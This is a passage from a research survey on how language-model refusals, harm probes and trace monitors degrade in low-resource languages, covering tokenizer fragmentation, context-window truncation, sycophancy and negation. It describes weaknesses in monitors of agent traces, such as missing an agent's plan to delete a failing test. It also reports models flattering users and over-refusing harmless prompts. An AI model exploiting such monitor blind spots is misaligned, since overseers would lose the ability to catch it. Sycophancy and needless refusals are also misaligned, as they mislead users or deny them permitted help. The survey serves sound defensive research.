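The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label refusals. They checked 600 of its labels in the low-resource languages and agreed with 92.5% of them. Most of the errors were false positives, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably a little lower than the table shows.

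Script doesn't explain this pattern well. Greek, Hebrew, Thai and Hindi each use a different non-Latin script, and Qwen refused 66% to 82% of harmful prompts in these languages. It refused only 23% in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet. Gemma refused 86% of the same Swahili prompts, so the language itself can't be the obstacle. But the two models differ in their tokenizers as well as their training data, so training data alone may not explain the gap.

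Some results also don't match the amount of data available. Llama refused only 57% of harmful prompts in Japanese, a high-resource language, and 51% in Korean, but more than 75% in Greek and Hebrew, which are in the same resource tier as Korean. However, the amount of web text in a language is only a rough guide to how much of it a developer used to train a given model.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, offers a cleaner comparison, because the three languages it adds all normally use Cyrillic. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, against 5% in English and 62% in Yoruba. Compliance roughly rises as language resources fall on a standard 0-to-5 scale, where Belarusian scores 3, Yoruba 2, and Bashkir and Tajik 1. It doesn't follow the number of speakers, since the model complied more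 often in Yoruba, which has 47 million, than in Belarusian, which has about 5 million. The highest rates may be too high, because Ivanova used WildGuard to identify refusals, and its English training data could easily lead it to miss one in Tajik.

Belarusian also benefits from its closeness to Russian. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian, but it is written in Cyrillic, while Persian uses the Arabic script. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B refused 67% of Aziz and colleagues' harmful prompts in Persian, but it may be unable to apply what it learned from Persian text to the same words in Cyrillic. If so, how much data a model can use for a language depends partly on the language's script.

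### Many speakers and little data

Many South Asian languages have tens of millions of speakers but relatively little digital text. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 of these languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. Researchers wrote the prompts in English about local issues such as caste, religion and politics, and native speakers translated them. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal.

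For a given model and prompt, the responses in all 12 languages got the same label only 12.8% of the time. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because one different label out of 12 breaks the agreement. If each language independently got the model's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would agree only about 12% of the time. GPT-4o's labeling errors also break agreement, and its labels matched human annotators' labels only moderately well, with a kappa of about 0.64.

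Hindi and Marathi had more safe responses and fewer ambiguous ones, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had high rates of both ambiguity and refusal. Punjabi has more speakers than Marathi, so models can evidently still do badly in a language with many speakers. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the pattern to scarce data, but they didn't measure how much text in each language the models were trained on.

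Some of the failures were excessive caution. Mistral-7B refused 62% of the harmless control prompts in Punjabi, whereas the models in Aziz and colleagues' study mostly kept answering harmless low-resource prompts. Scarce data can evidently push a model towards too much caution or too little, as it did with HaloGuard, so a developer can't tell from a language's lack of data whether to raise or lower a monitor's threshold.

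The rate of unsafe responses varied more by model than by language. Across all 12 languages, about 1% of Grok-3's responses and 3% of Claude Sonnet 4's were unsafe, compared with 46% of Mistral-7B's and 50% of Qwen 1.5's. The stronger models answered safely most of the time despite any shortage of Odia or Kannada training text. All of these models are well behind the frontier of late 2026.

### Whether models represent harm without acting on it

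A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers tell them apart by examining the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

Aziz and colleagues argue that the harm usually does register. They took the activation h(x) at the last token of each prompt x and averaged it separately over harmful and harmless prompts from ten high-resource languages. The difference between the averages, μ_H and μ_N, gives a direction v, and the position of a prompt along it gives a harm score s(x):

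v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖,  s(x) = h(x) · v

With this direction removed from the activations, Qwen stopped refusing almost entirely, and the other two models refused less than 15% of harmful prompts. The models therefore use this direction, or something closely tied to it, to decide whether to refuse.

The direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so they were less likely to reach the level at which the model refuses. Adding more of the direction to the activations restored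 many refusals.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found a much weaker connection. They tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and native speakers corrected the translations and wrote culturally adapted versions. They computed the average shift from safe to harmful prompts in English, r_en, and in each other language, r_ℓ, and measured how much of the English shift the other language reproduced:

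retained share = 100% × (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

For literal translations, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 pairs of language and model in their main results, and 27% in the other, Swahili on Llama. The share was negative in six pairs, which means that harmful prompts lay slightly further towards the safe end of the English direction than safe prompts did.

A small retained share and a high AUC can both be correct, because Oppong and colleagues measured the distance between the average harmful and average harmless prompt, while Aziz and colleagues measured how much the two groups overlap. Suppose the averages are 10 units apart along the English direction in English and 1 unit apart in Hausa, so the retained share is 10%. If individual Hausa prompts vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUC is 0.92 and a classifier could separate the two groups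 well. If the standard deviation is 2, the AUC is only 0.64.

The negative shares are harder to reconcile, because a direction on which harmful prompts score lower on average can't normally give a high AUC. On Qwen2.5, Oppong and colleagues found slightly negative shares for both Amharic and Swahili. Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above chance for the same two languages in the same model family, at almost the same layer (15, against 16). So these results do conflict, but the studies also used different prompts and built the direction from different languages (ten in one study, English alone in the other).

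Their conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. Oppong and colleagues also think the models may encode the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. They point out that literal and culturally adapted versions of harmful prompts produce nearly identical shifts within each language. This is weak evidence because both versions cover the same topics and both shifts are measured from the same set of safe prompts. Better evidence is a coherent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request it had clearly understood.

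Languages with more training data show a stronger connection between detecting harm and refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the harm directions for English and several Indic languages nearly coincide in the middle layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. It also reports that the change in activations that produces a refusal comes later and is almost unrelated to the harm direction. Such a model could detect harm equally well in two languages and refuse in only one.

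### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The choice of harmless prompts may explain much of the dispute. Aziz and colleagues compared harmful requests with everyday instructions, which differ in style as well as content. Differences in style can help a classifier tell the two apart. On a similar pair of datasets, Balani and Panda (2026) show in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that a classifier using only prompt length reached an AUC of 0.69.

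Balani and Panda trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on English prompts and tested it on nine other languages. The harmless prompts in the easy test were ordinary instructions, while those in the hard test came from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. Its last column converts the AUC from the hard test into recall at a 5% false positive rate, assuming that scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, as in the earlier threshold example.

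| Language | AUC, easy test | AUC, hard test | Implied recall, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 99% |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 90% |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 80% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 67% |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 31% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 30% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 8% |

The probe seems to work almost as well in Amharic as in English on the easy test, but it does little better than guessing in Amharic on the hard test. Aya Expanse gave nearly the same results. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself weakens in low-resource languages, and that Aziz and colleagues missed this because their harmless prompts were too easy.

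Translation could still account for part of the drop. The hard prompts often depend on the sense of one word, and a small translation model that picks the wrong sense of "kill" can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, yet the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Translation is therefore an unlikely explanation for Telugu, but it is harder to rule out for Amharic, which had the worst translations of the nine languages. The link with resource level also loses statistical significance once the analysis includes tokenizer fertility, and nine languages are too few to separate the two effects.

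The probe was also trained only on English examples. Its failure in Amharic shows that the English boundary doesn't transfer to Amharic, but the model may represent harm in Amharic along a different direction. A probe trained on hard Amharic prompts would help test whether it does.

Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harder harmful prompts, including some written locally in Indonesian and related regional languages. The best classifier for Gemma averaged about 90% accuracy across the harmful and harmless groups, but the harmless prompts were still easy. Results were weakest for privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, where the wording is less obviously harmful than in a request about weapons. Many of the things a trace monitor has to detect, such as a plan to delete a failing test, are worded just as ordinarily.

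### What recalibration can recover

In the threshold example, moving the threshold fully repaired a uniform drop in scores but couldn't restore a gap that had shrunk. The lower harm scores that Aziz and colleagues found are close to a uniform drop, and they tried the matching repair. They calibrated a classifier on the activations, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. They then strengthened the harm direction in prompts the classifier flagged and removed it from the rest. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 44% to 67%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 10% to 13%.

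Llama's results show why the local examples mattered. Before any intervention, the model refused harmful prompts in the low-resource languages 27 percentage points more often than harmless ones. That difference fell to 19 points with a threshold set only on high-resource languages, but rose to 42 with the local examples.

A monitor could gain more from this than a chat model does. After calibration, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful Amharic prompts on Qwen, but the model still didn't refuse most of the flagged prompts. A monitoring system could use the flag directly, without making the model refuse. It would need access to activations, which developers have for their own models and anyone has for open ones. OpenAI's monitoring system already starts with probes of this kind. The same technique might also help when an LLM monitor wrongly passes a trace, if the monitor's activations contain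 a signal that its verdict doesn't reflect.

Pushing a model towards refusal provides weaker evidence that such a signal exists. When Ivanova added the English refusal direction, compliance with harmful requests fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. This shows that the intervention can make the model refuse in Tajik, but not that the model can distinguish the Tajik requests it should refuse from the others. In the same model, harmful and harmless prompts formed poorly separated clusters in both languages.

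Calibration can't help where the signal is missing. In the hard Amharic test, where the AUC was 0.56, a threshold low enough to catch 64% of harmful prompts would also flag about 56% of harmless ones. Doing better would require new training, on labelled examples if the model already knows the language or on much more ordinary text if it doesn't.

Reasoning traces probably resemble the hard test more than the easy one, because a harmless trace that considers a misdeed and rejects it shares much of its vocabulary with a harmful one. If a developer calibrates a Swahili monitor on 32 harmful traces and 32 traces about cooking or holidays, the monitor could get a near-perfect result and still fail when an agent considers cheating and rejects the idea.

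## The view that script and tokenization cause the failures

Balani and Panda's results couldn't separate the effect of scarce training data from that of tokenizer fertility. Another explanation is that the failures come from the form in which text reaches the model. If a tokenizer cuts a word into nine fragments with no meaning of their own, the model has to piece the word together before it can judge the sentence. *The Script Tax* (2026) makes this case more generally. A multilingual model's tokenizer may treat scripts very differently, though people often assume the model works equally well in all of them.

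The evidence that tokenizers fragment some scripts is very strong because anyone can count the tokens. The evidence that this fragmentation makes models misjudge harm is much weaker. It comes mainly from one large study of which replies models prefer, and that study did not include monitors or reasoning traces.

### How a tokenizer breaks up a script

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary from sample text. A rule first cuts the text into chunks, roughly one per word, and no token may span two chunks. Each chunk is then converted into bytes, the units in which computers store text, and the 256 possible bytes become the first tokens. The program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full, often at 100,000 entries or more. In English it might join *t*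 and *h*, then *th* and *e*. After enough rounds, common words are mostly single tokens. The tokenizer processes new text by applying the same rule and then the same joins.

A language that makes up little of the sample text gets few joins, because its pairs are rarely the most frequent. Many scripts also use more bytes per character. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew or Arabic letter, and three for a Devanagari, Thai or Chinese character. The English word *Nepali* has six bytes, so five joins can turn it into one token. The Nepali word *nepālī* also has six characters in Devanagari, but they take 18 bytes and so need 17 joins. GPT-2's tokens average 1.66 bytes in Nepali text, little more than half a Devanagari character.

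The rule that cuts text into chunks can do even more damage. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a tokenizer for English and Nepali that used over four tokens per Nepali word. Adding more Nepali text did not help, because the cause was a rule from GPT-2 that defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. Nepali's script, Devanagari, is an abugida, in which each consonant has a built-in vowel and attached marks show any other vowel. Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, classes these vowel signs as marks instead of letters, so the rule cuts *nepālī* into six chunks that the tokenizer cannot later join.

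If P(s) is the set of chunks that the rule makes from a text s, and T(s) is the set of tokens, then

|T(s)| ≥ |P(s)|

because each chunk produces at least one token. This sets a minimum number of tokens per word before any training takes place. Regmi and colleagues tested it by training two tokenizers for each of five languages. The pairs differed only in whether the rule counted marks as part of a word.

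| Language | Minimum, letters only | Measured, letters only | Measured, marks included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 |

Raising Nepali's share of the training text from 5% to 95% reduced the letters-only tokenizer's output only from 4.84 tokens per word to 4.76, while the other tokenizer's fell from 1.97 to 1.47. A developer who saw only the high token counts could easily have blamed a shortage of Nepali text and spent months collecting more. The repair made English text only about 2% longer in tokens.

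The letters-only rule affects all 17 abugidas that Regmi and colleagues examined, including Thai, Burmese and Khmer. It leaves ordinary text in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese script intact. Arabic and Hebrew are mostly unaffected because modern writers leave out the vowel marks, but text with the marks restored breaks up about as badly as Devanagari. Of 1,345 popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, 63% have such a rule.

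Many of these models have a milder form of the letters-only rule than GPT-2. Llama 3's tokenizer is letters-only, yet it uses 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, well below the supposed minimum of 4.67. Newer patterns allow one non-letter at the start of a run of letters, so a vowel sign can join the consonant after it, and *nepālī* breaks into four chunks instead of six. Qwen3, the model family behind Qwen3Guard, uses this milder rule, while Qwen3.5's rule includes marks such as vowel signs. A guard can therefore inherit a problem with Hindi from its base model that more Hindi safety data will not remove, and a guard built on the next version of that model may not have the problem.

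### Tokens per word

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the usual formula for fertility in a collection of texts D, where spaces separate the words:

F(D) = Σ N_tok(x) / Σ N_word(x), summed over every text x in D

According to Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the number of tokens needed to encode equivalent text varied by a factor of 2 to 15 across languages. In the same year, Ahia and colleagues found that the price of processing equivalent text through commercial services could differ by a factor of ten.

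Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap, but unevenly. Regmi and colleagues measured these on the same sentences in English and Nepali:

| Tokenizer | Tokens per English word | Tokens per Nepali word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.28 | 10.97 | 8.6 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1.24 | 6.98 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.26 | 6.57 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23 | 4.29 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 3.76 | 3.0 |
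| Mistral NeMo | 1.27 | 3.17 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 1.28 | 3.13 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 2.32 | 1.9 |

DeepSeek-V3's rule includes marks, but its tokenizer still needs more than four tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a lack of Devanagari in its training text. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* reports wide differences in token premium even between single-language tokenizers trained on equal amounts of text, so data isn't the whole explanation.

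Ovcharov measured six tokenizers on parallel European texts and found that the average ranged from 1.23 tokens per word in English to 3.09 in Greek, with German at 1.76 and Polish at 2.25. Script alone doesn't predict these figures. Bulgarian, which is written in Cyrillic, averages 2.33 tokens per word, almost the same as Czech (2.28), which uses the Latin alphabet. Ukrainian, also written in Cyrillic, averages 2.66, and Ovcharov suggests this is because tokenizer developers used less Ukrainian text. The tokenizer can affect the count more than the language does. Llama 4 Maverick uses 2.29 tokens per Greek word, while Qwen3 uses 5.73.

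Fertility is also a crude measure of how well a model can read. Two versions of the tokenizer in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* had the same average fertility to four decimal places, although they split text in different places. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tokenizer tests, finds that higher fertility went with worse text prediction in languages the models had trained on, but with better prediction across 215 languages, 184 of them absent from training. The correlation between fertility and error across those 215 languages was −0.57. One possible reason is that short, byte-like tokens help a model predict text in a language it wasn't trained on. High fertility therefore may not do the most harm in the languages with the least data.

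### When a trace outgrows the monitor's window

Even a long window can be too short for a trace in a heavily fragmented language. Suppose an agent's trace takes 40,000 tokens in English and the monitor can read 128,000 at once. In a language with a token premium of 4, the same trace takes 160,000 tokens, and the monitor never sees the last 32,000. For an English length L, a premium p and a window W, the unread share is

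1 − W / (pL) = 1 − 128,000 / 160,000 = 20%

as long as pL is larger than W. In practice, slightly more would go unread, because the monitor's instructions also take up space.

Whether a Nepali trace fits in a monitor's context window depends on the tokenizer. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base-2503* lists a 128,000-token window and the Tekken tokenizer, which Mistral NeMo also uses. If a Nepali trace had as many words as its English equivalent, a trace of 40,000 tokens in English would take about 100,000 in Nepali with Tekken, and would fit. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer it would take about 209,000, and a monitor with the same window would miss almost two-fifths of it. The real Nepali counts are probably somewhat lower, since Nepali has no articles and attaches its equivalents of "of" and "to" to the preceding word.

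A coding agent's trace also contains program code, file names and error messages, which stay the same whatever language the prose is in. If these made up half of the 40,000 tokens, a premium of 4 on the other half would bring the total to 100,000. Truncation is therefore most likely in long traces that consist mainly of prose. A developer can avoid truncation by using a larger window or splitting the trace, although splitting may separate a plan from the reasoning that makes it suspicious.

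### Agreement with users in 38 languages

Truncation can't explain failures on short prompts, so the broader claim is that fragmentation damages a model's understanding of the text. Some evidence from outside safety research supports this. *When Multilingual Evaluation Assumptions Fail* (H and De Nardi, 2026) held data and architecture fixed and found that byte-pair encoding lowered a sentiment classifier's F1 on Nepali by up to 27 points compared with a tokenizer that keeps written syllables together.

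The largest study to link tokenization with a safety failure concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on 150 prompts for each of 33 topics in each of 38 languages, or about 1.1 million tests. In one example, a user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks the model to agree that taxation is theft. One prepared reply agrees and praises the scheme, while the other refuses and calls it tax fraud.

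The model doesn't write anything in this test. The researchers calculate how likely it finds each reply. For a prompt x and a reply y of N tokens t₁ to t_N, the score is the average log-probability per token:

S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

They count the model as sycophantic on that prompt if the agreeing reply scores higher. Their high-resource group has 19 languages, and their low-resource group has 14, including Hindi, Tamil and Persian. A third group, which they call zero-shot, contains Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which hardly appear in instruction-tuning data.

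| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model preferred the agreeing reply more often in the zero-shot group than in the high-resource group. The topic made little difference. Qwen's gap between the two groups was 20 points on dangerous topics such as illegal activities and 18 points on neutral ones such as entertainment.

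Shah and colleagues then ranked the languages by fertility and by sycophancy, and found a strong correlation between the two rankings in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, didn't fit the pattern. They were about as sycophantic in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but much more so in the zero-shot group. The researchers say that both models have tokenizers built to handle Indic scripts efficiently, and treat the contrast as evidence that fragmentation causes sycophancy. In their account, fragmented text gives the model a poorer representation of meaning, so its learned refusals fail to trigger and it defaults to agreeing with the user. They conclude that an inefficient tokenizer "permanently caps the safety potential of a language".

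### Agreement or guesswork

A model that couldn't read either reply would choose the agreeing one about half the time. Four of the six zero-shot averages lie between 45% and 57%, so much of the apparent rise in sycophancy could come from guessing. Shah and colleagues used prepared replies because it's hard to tell agreement from garbled text when grading free answers. This means the model doesn't have to write Khmer, but its difficulty reading Khmer can still affect the results.

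Several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. With 600 prompts on those topics per language, chance alone would almost never produce such a result. But the agreeing replies could be easier to predict whatever the user asked, perhaps because their translations use more common words than the translated refusals. Scoring the same replies after unrelated prompts would show how much of the preference comes from their wording.

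The outcome also depends on the tokenizer, because the score is the average log-probability per token. Suppose a model gives an agreeing reply a total log-probability of −30 and a refusal −32. If the tokenizer splits the replies into 20 and 25 tokens, their averages are −1.50 and −1.28, so the refusal scores higher. If another tokenizer splits the same replies into 60 and 62 tokens and the totals stay the same, the averages are −0.50 and −0.52, so the agreeing reply scores higher.

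Per-token prediction errors from different tokenizers aren't comparable, so Regmi and colleagues divide a model's total error by the number of bytes. Shah and colleagues avoid part of this problem by always comparing two replies under the same tokenizer. But a tokenizer may split refusals into smaller pieces than agreements, or the reverse, and this difference may vary between languages. Dividing by bytes or characters would remove the dependence on token counts.

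Their fertility figures are also flawed because they count tokens per word between spaces. Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between words, so a "word" may be a whole phrase. Regmi and colleagues leave fertility undefined for these languages. This error could inflate the correlation, because all three languages are in the zero-shot group, or weaken it, because Thai, Chinese and Japanese have the same problem and are in the high-resource group.

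Translation quality could matter as well. Two fluent speakers per language checked the translated prompts and replies, and they agreed 90% of the time. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the failures don't come from bad translations. But agreement between checkers doesn't directly measure quality, because two people who both reject a translation also agree. For nine high-resource languages, the study used a translation system that it didn't use for any low-resource or zero-shot language, so translation quality may vary between the groups.

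### What family and script add to the prediction

To see whether linguistic properties matter beyond resource level, Shah and colleagues fitted a regression to the sycophancy rate R of each language l:

R_l = β₀ + β₁ Tier_l + β₂ Family_l + β₃ Script_l + ε

Adding language family and script to a regression on resource group alone raised R², the share of the variation between languages that the regression accounts for, by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the model. The paper concludes that structural properties of languages influence sycophancy.

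R² never falls when a regression gains more categories, and here there are very many for 38 languages. The study lists ten families and 18 scripts, and 13 of the scripts occur in only one language each. A language with its own script category gets its own coefficient, which fits its sycophancy rate perfectly whatever the cause. If every listed family and script has a separate category, the fuller regression has 23 more independent coefficients than the simpler one. With 35 degrees of freedom left after the resource groups, categories that had nothing to do with sycophancy would raise R² by an average of

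(1 − R² for resource group alone) × 23/35

| Model | R², resource group alone | R², with family and script | Increase | Expected increase from unrelated categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
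| Sarvam-M | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

None of the increases is clearly larger than unrelated categories would produce. Most are smaller, possibly because the researchers merged some of the rarer scripts. If they did, the increase expected from unrelated categories would also be smaller, so script could still have a real effect. Showing that effect would require correcting the regression for the number of categories or testing it on languages that weren't used to fit it.

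Even a corrected regression would have trouble isolating the effect of script in the languages that matter most. Shah and colleagues report that the Khmer, Lao and Burmese scripts predict high sycophancy, but each script belongs to only one language in the study, and all three languages are in the zero-shot group. A high rate in Khmer could come from the script, the lack of training data, the translation or anything else particular to Khmer.

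### Sarvam-M kept a general-purpose tokenizer

The contrast with Sarvam-M seems weaker as evidence for tokenization than it first appears, because the model evidently kept the tokenizer of Mistral Small, the general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters that Sarvam AI started from. *Sarvam-M* reports that the company tried adding tokens for Indian languages to the vocabulary, but the model lost much of its knowledge and further training didn't restore it. Sarvam AI lists this among its failed experiments.

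Sarvam AI changed the training by writing about a third of its examples in ten Indian languages, then using reinforcement learning on tasks that included Indian-language prompts. Sarvam-M answered 79% of general-knowledge questions in Indian languages correctly, compared with 64% for Mistral Small. On the company's test of everyday conversation, its score in Odia rose from 3.43 to 7.82 out of 9. That gain may be inflated, because Sarvam AI used the same scoring model to choose which model would write its training examples. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a tokenizer permanently limits what a model can do in a language, at least for general ability.

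The zero-shot average is also hard to interpret because it includes Odia, which Shah and colleagues count as zero-shot for every model although it was one of Sarvam AI's ten training languages. If Sarvam-M's rate in Odia was close to its low-resource average of 19.5%, the other four languages must average about 66% to bring the group to 56.8%. That is well above chance and would suggest that Sarvam-M tends towards the agreeing reply in languages it wasn't trained on.

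Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* reports that Gemma 3's tokenizer uses fewer tokens per word in Indian languages than Llama 3.1's or Mistral Small 3.1's. It also reports that Gemma has a built-in understanding of several Indian languages, so the models differ in training data as well as tokenizer. In the low-resource group, where most of the languages are Indian, Gemma's sycophancy rate is 26.9% and Sarvam-M's is 19.5%. If the tokenizer were decisive, Gemma's rate should be lower than Sarvam-M's.

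Shah and colleagues name training data coverage as the deciding factor when they present their results, but name the tokenizer in their discussion. They don't compare Sarvam-M with Mistral Small, which has the same tokenizer but not the Indian-language training. If Mistral Small were much more sycophantic than Sarvam-M in Hindi and Tamil, training would be the likely reason.

In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) compared sycophancy on English prompts, literal Hindi translations and culturally adapted Hindi prompts in four open models, and concluded that cultural adaptation drives the difference between languages. The literal and adapted Hindi prompts share a script and tokenizer, so fragmentation is unlikely to cause any difference between them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their direct translations don't capture local forms of sycophancy.

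### From preferred replies to monitoring

Preferring one reply over another also differs from monitoring. A model may favour an agreeable answer to a user in Khmer and still flag another model's Khmer trace that describes tax fraud. An LLM monitor that returns a numerical score or a one-word English verdict avoids averaging over a fragmented reply, though it must still process the fragmented trace.

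The models in the sycophancy study are far smaller than the frontier models that now monitor other agents. Shah and colleagues say they used small models because closed models don't reveal the probabilities the test needs, and because people with limited internet access are more likely to use small ones. They expect larger models to do better in zero-shot languages and the dependence on tokenization to persist, but they haven't tested this.

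The refusal rates in Aziz and colleagues' study are a rough check on the tokenizer view. Qwen2.5-7B refused far more harmful prompts in Greek than in Swahili, even though Qwen3's nearly identical tokenizer splits Greek into many small pieces and Swahili's Latin letters take only one byte each. A monitor built on Qwen2.5-7B might therefore recognise harm in a Greek trace but run out of context before the end, yet miss harm in a Swahili trace that fits easily.

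## The view that morphology and word order cause the failures

On this view, monitors fail because languages differ in where they put the information that separates a harmful plan from a harmless one. English marks negation with a separate word, "not", before the main verb. Other languages may mark it with a suffix or at the end of the sentence, and may leave out who is acting. A monitor might therefore misread Turkish grammar even with plenty of Turkish training data and a suitable tokenizer.

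None of the studies below measured an effect of morphology or word order on a monitor reading non-English traces. Researchers have tested how models handle negation and missing subjects, but in grammar tests and translation rather than in monitoring. Two other claims are still conjecture. One is that negation late in a sentence misleads monitors that score text as it is written. The other is that monitors based on word counts do worse in languages where words take many forms.

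### A suffix that reverses the plan

In Turkish, a suffix inside the verb separates a plan from a refusal:

- *yap-acağ-ım* (do-FUTURE-I), "I will do it"
- *yap-ma-yacağ-ım* (do-NOT-FUTURE-I), "I will not do it"

A monitor that overlooks the Turkish negative suffix *-ma-* would flag a refusal as a plan. It could also miss harmful omissions. For example, *Kullanıcıya söylemeyeceğim* means "I won't tell the user", but without *-me-* (the same suffix with a different vowel) it means "I will tell the user".

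The negative suffix is also easy to confuse with others. In *silmeyeceğim* ("I will not delete"), *-me-* negates the verb, but in *silmeyi düşünüyorum* ("I'm thinking of deleting"), the same letters turn the verb into a noun. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), a study of Turkish multiple-choice questions, used a spelling rule to find negative questions and had to exclude words such as *namaz* ("ritual prayer") that only look negative.

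*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of negation across languages. It has 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages, built around words that normally need a negation or a similar trigger, such as "anymore". Each pair contrasts a correct sentence, such as "She does not drink milk anymore", with an ungrammatical one, such as "She drinks milk anymore". In one Turkish pair, *Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı* ("Ahmet didn't do anything") becomes ungrammatical when *yaptı* ("did") replaces *yapmadı* ("didn't do"). A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

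The table compares three kinds of model. The simplest predicts each word from the four before it. The next two columns show small neural models trained on a single language, with the equivalent of 100 megabytes or one gigabyte of English text. The last column averages 12 multilingual models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

| Language | Usual negation | Word-sequence model | Small model, 100 MB | Small model, 1 GB | Multilingual models |
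|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Separate word | 62.3% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 98.5% |
| Dutch | Separate word | 60.2% | 66.6% | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| Icelandic | Separate word | 53.2% | 76.6% | 91.5% | 77.7% |
| Czech | Prefix | 52.8% | 74.5% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Persian | Prefix | 34.1% | 89.3% | 97.6% | 94.8% |
| Turkish | Suffix | 40.7% | 62.7% | 93.2% | 94.6% |

Turkish was the hardest language for models trained on 100 megabytes of text, but models trained on ten times as much scored about the same in Turkish as in English. The Turkish negative suffix seems to increase how much text a model needs without limiting how well it can eventually do. Even that is uncertain, since Dutch was nearly as hard at 100 megabytes and the sentences differ between languages. The multilingual models did worst in Icelandic, which has a separate word for "not" but much less text than English.

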